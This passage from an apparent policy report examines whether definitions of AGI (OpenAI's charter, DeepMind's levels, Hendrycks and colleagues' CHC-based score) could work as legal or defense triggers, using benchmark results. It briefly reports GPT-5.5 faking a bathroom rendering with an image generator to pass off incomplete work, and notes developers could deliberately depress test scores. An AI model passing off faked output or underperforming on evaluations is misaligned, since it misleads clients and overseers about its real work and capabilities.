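OpenAI's July announcement reported a score of 46.9 percent for the same model. That is probably an average with partial credit, since the average score in Sun and colleagues' results works out to about 42 percent. On OpenAI's scale, Astra scored 59.3 percent in September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5 percent.

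| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Design, video, audio, 3D models | Files made in professional software |
| Graders | Experts choosing between unlabeled work | Three people judging as a client would | Mostly scripts |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% won or tied | 6.3% accepted | 24.0% fully passed |
| Latest top score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 41.3% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 59.3% (Astra, September 2026), probably with partial credit |

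### Why one model gets such different scores

If a statute had set the threshold for AGI at 50% on GDPval, GPT-5.5 would have qualified in April 2026, but it would have fallen far short of the same threshold on the Remote Labor Index.

Much of the gap probably comes from the type of work. Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index leans toward multimedia, because evaluators must be able to judge a project by looking or listening, and models are weaker there than with text. Clear instructions also help models on GDPval. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of health care and finance work, reports that expert graders rated 89 percent of GDPval's public tasks as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. But the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects also come with all the necessary information, so instructions can't explain the whole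 difference.

The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They needed only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

The grading rules differ too. A well-presented report with one wrong total might still win a comparison on GDPval, but a script that checked the total would fail it. Scores also depend on the software around the model. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.4 fully passed 7.2 percent of tasks in Codex and 20.5 percent in another agent program, OpenClaw. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that a score depends jointly on the model, its tools, its working environment and the method of checking. The Remote Labor Index's set-up has changed since the first tests, when agents had one hour per project.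 By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, better software and a second AI agent to criticize their drafts, so part of the rise in scores since 2025 comes from better conditions rather than better models.

None of the three benchmarks directly shows whether a system can do "most" work. GDPval includes work from 16 of the 55 fields in Sun and colleagues' classification, and the Remote Labor Index includes work from 14. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds a systematic mismatch between the work that agent benchmarks cover and the work where people and money are concentrated. All three benchmarks leave out physical labor, and the Remote Labor Index also excludes teamwork and projects that require talking to the client.

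Mazeika and colleagues think that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having merely trained for the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as well. But the benchmarks used to measure such work exclude whatever is hard to grade, so their tasks are not a random sample of it. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) therefore recommends that designers state which work a benchmark represents and which part of that work the score evaluates. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores would change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more of their time delegating and checking.

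### Evidence from jobs and output

A government could look for AGI in economic statistics instead of benchmarks. If AI did most paid work, employment and output figures would eventually show it, and a developer would find them much harder to manipulate than a test score. However, Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption rates and AI's contribution to growth "lagging indicators", because new technologies spread slowly. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January, uses it privately until June and then sells it to companies that need a year to reorganize. A clear effect on employment figures would first appear about a year and a half after the model was finished.

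The statistics also don't separate what AI can do from what people let it do, the problem Kapoor and Narayanan raised with their example of the medical researcher. A recession can cut office jobs without any advance in AI, and managers may dismiss staff because they wrongly expect AI to replace them. Building data centers also adds to GDP before the computers inside have done any work. Negele and colleagues warn against inferring capability directly from adoption. They found that some early studies of AI agents in offices showed hints of higher productivity, while others reported a negligible effect.

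Researchers also disagree about why AI's economic effects have been smaller than its test results would suggest. Sun and colleagues largely blame the tests, which rarely involve long professional tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that adoption is slow, which could also explain the gap. Employment data alone cannot settle this, because weak AI and capable but unused AI look the same in them. If models passed nearly all of a realistic test and the economy still barely changed, slow adoption would be the better explanation.

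Statistics are the proper basis for decisions about unemployment, and they could confirm years later that a finding of AGI was right, but an intelligence agency needs an answer sooner.

### The leading models of autumn 2026

OpenAI said at Astra's launch on September 3, 2026, that the model likely marked the onset of AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compares this claim with the charter's wording. The evidence on autonomy is fairly strong. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate AI agents. People still choose the goals, and an OpenAI researcher at the Astra launch expected them to direct the work "at a much higher level".

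The leading models very likely pass on well-specified office work if a tie with experts is enough, since GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts in 85 percent of comparisons and OpenAI has since released two stronger generations. They fail on freelance projects, where Fable 5.2 scores highest at 41.3 percent and Astra, the model that prompted OpenAI's claim, scores about half that. The charter literally covers all paid work, and these benchmarks don't show any model passing that standard. The most defensible answer for autumn 2026 is that no public model meets the charter's definition, although one could argue that several meet a version limited to desk work.

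That answer may soon change. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9 percent on the Remote Labor Index, and a single new version more than doubled that score. Another gain half as large would take the score past 50 percent.

### The definition as a trigger

The best argument for an economic definition is that it tracks something governments already care about. Taxes on wages fund a large share of public spending, and over time a country's military strength depends partly on what it can produce. A system that could do most jobs could presumably also do much of the planning, logistics and analysis that armed forces depend on. Courts and statisticians also have more experience with wages and prices than with measures of intelligence.

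A careful drafter could remove much of the charter's vagueness. A hypothetical clause might take effect when:

> a panel appointed by the Secretary of Labor finds that a single AI system, given the instructions and files a human contractor would receive and no further help, can produce work that a paying client would accept on projects making up more than half the value, at 2025 prices, of a fixed sample of computer-based work.

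This fixes the denominator, the base year and the standard of quality, and it makes clear that matching people is enough. It would suit a duty to review unemployment insurance or retraining programs. As a trigger for defense or intelligence action, both the charter's wording and this improved version have trouble with the six tests:

1. *Observable*: partly. Outsiders can test a model once they have access to it, but companies use models internally first. OpenAI's researchers were already relying heavily on GPT-5.6 during internal testing, before its general release. A foreign military laboratory would offer no access and might never sell anything.
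2. *Agreed*: the charter's wording fails, because the same evidence supports a yes for office work and a no for all work. The clause does better, though graders would still differ. On GDPval, human experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94 percent of the time, but that was when nearly every project was a clear failure, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.
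3. *Early enough*: economic statistics fail. Benchmarks can give an answer within weeks of a model's completion, but a dangerous ability may appear long before a system can do half of all paid work.
4. *Tied to a specific danger or action*: this is the definition's worst failure for defense purposes. OpenAI reports that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework, while the same model completes only about a fifth of the freelance projects. A system could also pass by making floor plans and advertisements that threaten nobody. And because AI researchers earn a tiny share of all wages, a system that automated their work would barely affect the total, even though it might speed up AI progress enormously.
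5. *Hard to game*: mixed. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, which makes it difficult to train for the test. But a company that wanted a low score could run its model in poor software. Cheaper grading would make inflated scores easier, too. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent where human evaluators gave 6.3 percent. In one architecture project GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a bathroom rendering, and an evaluator could catch this only by opening the crude 3D model that came with it.
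6. *Decided by a named body*: the charter's definition names nobody. The clause names a panel, but a drafter could attach the same panel to any other definition.

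## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. An official could use these grades to report that a system had reached a certain level without announcing that AGI had arrived. Under an economic definition, by contrast, a system either is AGI or isn't, and a single new model can change the answer. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, published the work as a position paper in 2024. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier, is one of the eight authors.

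They compared nine earlier definitions and related ideas, including Gubrud's and OpenAI's, and drew six principles from them:

1. *Capabilities, not processes.* What matters is what a system can do. It doesn't have to think as people do or be conscious.
2. *Generality and performance.* A chatbot that attempts every kind of problem but often gets the mathematics wrong has breadth without enough skill.
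3. *Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones.* A robot body would make a system more general, but AGI doesn't need one. It does need metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. *Potential, not deployment.* A system that can do the work in a test qualifies, even if nobody uses it.
5. *Ecological validity.* The tests should resemble things that people value in real life, even if such tests are harder to grade.
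6. *The path to AGI, not a single endpoint.* Each level should have its own tests and its own list of risks.

Counting potential instead of deployment suits a trigger well, because it covers models in internal use and avoids the delay in employment statistics.

### Performance, generality and autonomy

The performance scale uses percentiles, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 percent of the comparison group. For Level 2 and above, that group is adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

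| Level | Performance | Narrow systems, 2023 | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
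| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's level depends on the minimum performance it achieves across most tasks, not on its best results. "Levels of AGI" rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall.

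A statute that used the Google DeepMind levels as a trigger would have to name a specific level. A clause that took effect when a system "is AGI under the Google DeepMind levels" would arguably have applied to ChatGPT in 2023. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI best matched most earlier definitions, and that OpenAI's idea of replacing labor was closer to Virtuoso AGI. The statute should also specify the edition of the paper, because the 2025 revision, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

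A separate scale covers autonomy, meaning how people and the system divide the work:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | What would probably make it workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Not applicable |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
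| 3: Collaborator | The two work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. "Levels of AGI" predicted what ability would make each level of autonomy possible, and those predictions have not been especially accurate. The way Claude Fable 5.2 runs long engineering projects already looks a lot like autonomy Level 4, which the paper associated with Expert AGI. Unless today's models qualify as Expert AGI, that degree of autonomy has arrived early. Drafters could also confuse the two scales, because "Expert" is Level 3 for performance and Level 4 for autonomy.

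### What counts as "most"

"Levels of AGI" explicitly leaves open which tasks belong in the test, what share of them a system must pass, and whether any are compulsory. It proposes no benchmark, on the grounds that people from many organizations and disciplines should help design one. It says that a system passing "the majority" of such a benchmark could be assumed to have reached the level, but also that the required share would probably be "a very high percentage", which is a much stricter rule.

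Suppose a system is tested on a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks. It reaches at least the median for skilled adults on 80 of them, including 30 on which it also reaches the 90th percentile. The system is Competent AGI if "most" means more than half of the tasks, but not if it means at least 90 percent. It is not Expert AGI under either rule, because 30 tasks are too few.

Small changes to the test can also change the result:

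| Change | Tasks at or above the median | If "most" is over half | If "most" is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 100 (80%) | Competent | Not Competent |
| The organizers drop 12 tasks that the system failed | 80 of 88 (91%) | Competent | Competent |
| The organizers add 60 tasks that the system fails | 80 of 160 (50%) | Not Competent | Not Competent |
| Measurement error affects the 50 weaker passes | About 55 of 100 (55%) | Competent | Not Competent |

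In the last row, the system is assumed to be exactly at the median on the 50 tasks it passes without reaching the 90th percentile. Test errors will put it below the median on about half of them. Analysts had the same problem with bombs of exactly 150 kilotons. The organizers could also change the list for innocent reasons. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" that gains new tasks over time, so a system could lose its level without getting any worse.

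The choice of comparison group can matter even more. Suppose 1 adult in 100 can program, and a system programs better than 40 percent of those who can. The system is at the 40th percentile of programmers, which is below Competent, but above the 99th percentile of all adults, because it beats the 99 percent who can't program as well as 40 percent of the rest. The paper clearly intends the comparison with programmers, but it doesn't say how much skill a person needs to count as one, and including people who have only taken an evening course would lower the median.

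The paper also doesn't specify who should run the tests. It suggests that the documentation for frontier models should report their mix of levels, but developers write that documentation. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that governments should examine who wrote a definition of AGI, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. The answers can affect company valuations and trigger regulation. The levels were written by a company that is trying to build AGI, which doesn't make them wrong but is a good reason for someone else to certify the results.

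Aguilera Briones also applied several families of definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance, and not under approaches that place a system within a scheme of capabilities, as the levels do. On the levels, the leading language models were at Emerging AGI, and no public system had reached Competent AGI. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so other scorers or newer models might produce a different result.

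### DeepMind's later measurements

In March 2026 DeepMind researchers, again including Legg and the levels paper's lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, tried to fill some of these gaps. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. A different group's ten-domain AGI score also starts from human psychology but produces a single percentage.

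The DeepMind method has three steps. First, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent third party audits the tasks and results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Third, the researchers calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten scores.

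This is a stricter and clearer standard than "most tasks". According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Suppose the 100 tasks in the example include ten for each faculty. If the 20 failures are spread evenly, the system still does well on eight out of ten tasks in every faculty. If all 20 are in learning and social cognition, it fails every task in both, with the same total score.

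The comparison group has also changed, to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education, whether or not they have the skill in question. This group is easier to define than "skilled adults" but also easier to beat at anything that takes special training. For example, a defense ministry worried about hacking would learn little from knowing that a model hacks better than the typical high school graduate.

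Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would amount to AGI, and they drew profiles only for three hypothetical systems. Profiling real systems would have been difficult because good tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition were largely missing. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition on the data science platform Kaggle to build such tests.

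Another DeepMind paper from that year does contain figures for real models. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, wanted to measure how uneven a model's profile is. They convert each score into a distance from the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The example uses a mathematics competition, where the model is compared with expert contestants, and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 in mathematics, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so its z-score was 1.99. On the puzzles it scored 41 percent against a human average of 64.2 percent, for a z-score of −1.02. Gemini 3 Pro's z-scores were 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles. The standard deviation of the two z-scores fell from 1.50 to 0.91, so the newer model performed more evenly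 across the two tests.

The paper doesn't convert these numbers into levels, but the levels can be estimated if human scores follow a bell curve. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at about the 98th percentile in mathematics, which is Expert, and the 15th on the puzzles, which is below Competent. Gemini 3 Pro was just under the 99th percentile in mathematics and at about the 68th on the puzzles. A benchmark of only these two tasks would therefore rate it Competent AGI, which is not a credible result. The paper gives the figures only to illustrate the method.

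Neither of these 2026 papers places a current model on the levels. Legg came closest to doing so in a September interview with the Financial Times, after OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), he thought it too early to declare AGI and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition. He gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. In *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Constantin (2026) summarizes the company's position as AGI being close. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language", by which he meant the early language models. In terms of the levels, Agüera y Arcas counts Emerging AGI as AGI, while Legg would reserve the term for something like Competent AGI, but the levels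 can't settle which meaning a law should use.

Judging by benchmarks of paid work, leading models are probably at least Competent at well-specified office tasks, though they still fail at most freelance projects. Whether they are Competent on "most" cognitive tasks depends on the rule that the 2023 paper left out.

### A memo to the president

The levels appeared in national security advice within about a year. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the incoming president from a Washington think tank, cites the DeepMind paper and tells him to expect "the next level of AGI" that year. It does not specify the level, which would have been Competent AGI on the 2023 scale. The memo bases the timing on a blog post by Sam Altman and a magazine article, not on any test.

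The memo then argues that because AI progresses in levels, one can compare the United States with China at the current level. It compares them on the number and quality of language models, private investment, new companies, patents and publications. Of these, only the quality of the models has much to do with a level. A country could lead in patents without having a system that reaches the median of skilled adults at any task. The memo also notes that "virtuoso levels of AGI are not here yet" and looks at national ambitions instead.

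The paper recommends several "moonshot" programs, including a computing cluster for AGI on a military installation near Washington. It calls for the National Security Council to prepare options to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that a rival has weaponized against the United States. It also recommends controlling the spread of AGI with the methods used for chemical and biological weapons, including export controls.

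The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo does not tie its proposals to a level of AGI. It calls for the moonshots to begin at once and makes the attack options depend on what a rival's system does, with biological weapons platforms, autonomous cyberattack systems and propaganda aimed at Americans as examples. A rival system's behavior is probably a better condition than "Virtuoso AGI" would have been, but using it means the levels do not affect what the memo recommends. A later proposal for Pentagon "tiers" of AGI raises the same question of what each tier is for.

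### Whether a defense ministry could use the levels

The strongest argument for using the levels is that a government could scale its response to them. In a hypothetical scheme, Competent AGI might require a briefing to the National Security Council, Expert AGI might require a company to guard its model weights to a military standard, and Exceptional AGI might trigger crisis talks with rivals. A mistaken finding of Competent AGI would lead only to an unnecessary briefing. Officials would also get practice at making the judgment before anything drastic depended on it, which a single AGI threshold would not allow.

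On the six tests, the 2026 framework improves on the original levels but leaves the main weakness alone:

| Test | The 2023 levels | With the 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Partly: testers need access to the model and a benchmark that doesn't exist | Partly: the method is clearer, but access is still necessary |
| Agreed | No: "most" and "skilled adults" are too vague | Better: it has ten faculties and a defined group of adults, but no line for AGI |
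| Early enough | Partly: low levels give notice of high ones, but one dangerous ability can run ahead | Partly, for the same reason |
| Tied to a specific danger or action | No | No |
| Hard to game | Doubtful: whoever chooses the tasks can move the result | Better: it has private tasks and an outside audit, but a developer could hold a model back |
| Decided by a named body | No | No: it calls for an auditor but doesn't name one |

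A graded response makes sense only if each level calls for something different. Each biosafety level, for example, specifies what containment a laboratory should use. Morris and colleagues recognized that their levels lacked this and suggested adding test items matched to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which link dangerous abilities to precautions. They also sketched the risks that might come with each level. They expected job losses at Expert AGI and most of the extreme risks at Virtuoso AGI and above, with human misuse the main concern before that. But the hacking incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 happened when Legg, for one, thought AGI had not arrived at all.

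Competent AGI is the most promising level for a defense trigger. Morris, Altman and colleagues argue that a complex attack rarely depends on one skill, since it takes reasoning, coding and knowledge of the target together. A system with no serious weakness might carry out such an attack alone, while a very uneven one would need people to fill the gaps. This is a reason to watch a system's weakest abilities if the worry is a runaway AI or a lone amateur. The argument is much weaker for a foreign intelligence service, which has plenty of people to fill the gaps. Morris and colleagues also warn that anyone who tracks only the general level could be surprised by a sudden jump in one ability, such as automated searches for software flaws that endanger power grids or banks before defenses catch up.

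The generality scale hides this case almost completely because it has only two settings, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this and proposed five levels of generality instead. Jim Mitre's million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent, would be at Level 4 in one trade. If they were poor at everything else, DeepMind's scheme would class them as narrow, like a chess computer.

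It is hard to see what a ministry should do differently when a system moves from the 89th to the 90th percentile on most tasks. The number of copies may matter more. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图：1亿人类水平的AI就是ASI* (2026) describes a June 2026 DeepMind paper, co-written by Legg, which argues that growth in computing power could produce superintelligence even if each AI stayed at human level. A thousand copies that multiplied tenfold every year would become 100 million in five years. The military situation would surely change in that time, even though the performance level would not. Superhuman AGI would certainly justify a different defense policy, but the ministry would have needed that policy years before such a system arrived.

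The autonomy scale may be more useful in practice, at least for a ministry's own systems. A rule could require a senior officer's approval before any system that selects targets moves from Consultant to Collaborator, and inspectors could check how military units actually use the system. The scale would be a poor basis for judging a rival's systems, because the rival could change their autonomy overnight by altering their permissions.

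## Definitions by breadth of human cognitive abilities

Anyone applying Google DeepMind's levels has to choose the tasks, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies them. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. To make that testable, it provides a long list of tasks, many with pass marks, which together produce a score from 0 to 100 percent, and a system must score 100 percent to count as AGI.

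The lead author, Dan Hendrycks, runs the Center for AI Safety and has proposed a way for states to deter one another's AI projects. His 32 co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities on which the list is based.

### A theory of how people differ

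That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists. It came out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Suppose a psychologist gives many people a set of tests. People who do well on one number puzzle usually do well on the others, but they are only slightly better than average at telling musical notes apart. The psychologist would infer that number puzzles and pitch tests depend on largely different abilities.

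CHC draws on about a century of such studies and sorts abilities into three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow skills, such as remembering pairs of words. The middle layer contains about 16 broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top layer is a single general factor, *g*, included because people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be fairly strong in the rest. The broad abilities also age differently. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) states that mental speed peaks at about 18 or 19, while acquired knowledge peaks later and lasts longer.

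Nearly all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow CHC, at least implicitly. Hendrycks and colleagues could therefore draw on decades of work by psychologists who designed tests to separate one ability from another.

### Ten domains at 10 percent each

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted CHC's broad abilities into ten domains and gave each a tenth of the score. They left out touch and physical movement to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

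| Domain (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
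| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number learned two days ago | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find a way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech in a noisy room | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Press a key on seeing a blue flash | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain consists of smaller abilities with their own points. Arithmetic, for example, is worth two points, and a model earns both by correctly answering more than 95 percent of a standard set of school word problems, provided it hasn't memorized them. Four of the ten points for reasoning depend on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a grid. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles. A model earns one point for reaching the 50th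 percentile among people and two for reaching the 90th. It can earn these points once on puzzles shown as pictures and again on puzzles described in words. GPT-5 earned two of the four points.

To test long-term memory storage, a tester might teach the model a made-up cipher with a name, let it go through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask it in a new session to encrypt a message with that cipher. The tester disables internet search and other external tools. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero in this domain.

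Nobody appears to have published an AGI score for a model released in 2026. In August 2026, the website on which Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved since then. The research group Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150.0 on its index of general capability and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5. That gain can't be converted into points on the AGI score, because the index does not show whether the newer model has specific abilities, such as remembering a phone number for two days. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. They were probably right, but a government that wanted to check would have to test the models itself.

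### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

The AGI score is the plain average of the ten domain scores, so a system that scores 90 percent in nine domains and zero in the tenth gets 81 percent. The system's geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be zero because one of the scores is zero. If a statute set the AGI threshold at 80 percent, the system would meet it under the plain average but not under the geometric mean.

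| Averaging rule | Nine domains at 90, one at 0 | Nine at 90, one at 10 | All ten at 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (arithmetic) mean | 81 | 82 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 72 | 81 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 50 | 81 |
| Lowest score only | 0 | 10 | 81 |

The choice of averaging rule makes no difference if the threshold is 100 percent, where Hendrycks and colleagues set it, because each of these averages reaches 100 only when every domain does. But a law could hardly use that threshold, because it requires a system to keep a musical beat and judge which of two chords sounds more dissonant. A system could outperform people at everything a defense ministry cares about and still score only 98 percent because it failed the music tests. A drafter would probably choose a lower threshold, and the averaging rule would then matter a great deal.

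Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strength in one domain make up for total failure in another. Fourati proposes a family of averages, known as generalized means, in which a single number, *p*, controls how far that can happen:

score(p) = [(s1^p + s2^p + ... + s10^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s1 to s10 are the ten domain scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the plain average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* keeps falling. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

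Fourati applied this to an earlier version of the scores. GPT-5 scores 58 percent when *p* is 1, 50 percent when *p* is 0.5, 16 percent when *p* is 0, and close to zero for most negative values. Its overall score falls from 58 percent to 24 percent, and GPT-4's falls from 27 percent to 7 percent.

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, not 16. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, in effect a millionth of full marks. If the replacement were a thousandth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 31. No practical memory test could distinguish a model that remembers a millionth of what it should from one that remembers a thousandth, so the result depends partly on a number that nobody can measure.

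The measure is also very sensitive to small gains from zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its plain average would rise only from 58 to 61, but its overall score under Fourati's formula would jump from 24 to about 55. If memory is what limits these systems, a jump that large may be justified. Fourati offers little outside evidence for the lower scores, mainly GPT-5's results of 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark. Those results are closer to 24 than to 58, but the overall score also depends on the range chosen for *p*.

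Both measures lose information by reducing an uneven profile to a single number. A system with perfect memory and no mathematical ability could have the same total as GPT-5 but be useful for different things. The ten domain scores also hide some of the unevenness. GPT-5's 6 points for auditory processing include full marks for transcribing speech and none for rhythm, musical judgment or telling similar speech sounds apart. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 percent and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

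### Whether the list measures the right things

Reasoning tests predict people's performance on many other tests, which might justify giving reasoning extra weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this may not be true of machines. They therefore weight the domains equally, which is easy to defend as neutral, and call their weights one of many possible choices. Reynolds (2025) replies in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weighting is itself a strong claim, since it makes speed as important as memory. A system needs memory to build on its experience, but it can learn without being fast.

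Reynolds offers illustrative weights based partly on how closely each ability tracks *g* in people. Reasoning gets 14 percent, knowledge and mathematics 13 percent each, and speed 6 percent. With these weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to about 64 percent because memory storage also loses weight, from 10 percent to 7. This is odd, since Reynolds's argument begins with the importance of memory. Reynolds's other proposal deals with memory better. Testers would repeat the tests after a delay, so that a model whose reasoning score fell from 70 to 30 percent overnight would not be credited with the 70 percent.

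A more basic objection is that CHC describes how people differ, not everything they can do. Almost every healthy adult knows that baking bread takes longer than making a sandwich, so psychologists learn very little by asking about it, but a machine might get it wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet this objection by including many easy items, such as the bread question. They also argue that humans are the only example of general intelligence available to copy.

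It is harder to predict a machine's other abilities from a test score than a person's. People's broad abilities tend to go together, so a good result in one domain is a reason to expect decent results in others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but showed no ability to store new memories, a combination not found in any well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat the reasoning tests as a measure of reasoning, not of a system's overall intelligence. There is some evidence of a general factor behind machines' abilities too, since studies they cite found that many AI abilities correlate highly with the amount of computation used in initial training.

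Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, which Burnell and colleagues published five months later, also has ten parts, but the lists differ. It leaves out speed as a faculty because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, which accounts for 7 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. Faster chips alone might recover some of those points. Burnell and colleagues also expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that people lack, which a list copied from human psychology would omit.

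Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier measures, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Some of its pass marks come from human results, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't report what a group of well-educated adults would score overall. They explain that 100 percent represents mastery of everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires. Full marks on the pattern puzzles require the 90th percentile, so many graduates would not qualify as generally intelligent by this standard.

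Researchers also disagree about whether to count tools when testing a model's abilities. A model with no long-term memory can compensate by rereading its notes or keeping a long record of earlier work in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. It can also search the internet for facts it would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, overload the model's attention and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because the parts are becoming hard to separate and people will use them together anyway. They admit that this is a little like saying that someone becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

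For defense purposes, it is better to test the whole system, since an attacker would use every tool available. The workarounds may also be more effective than Hendrycks and colleagues expected. If Claude Fable 5.2 completes its days-long engineering projects by keeping good notes, a test without tools would greatly understate what it can do.

### Dangerous systems that are not AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues do not present AGI as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. They list several other "strategically relevant" kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it:

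- Pandemic AI could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
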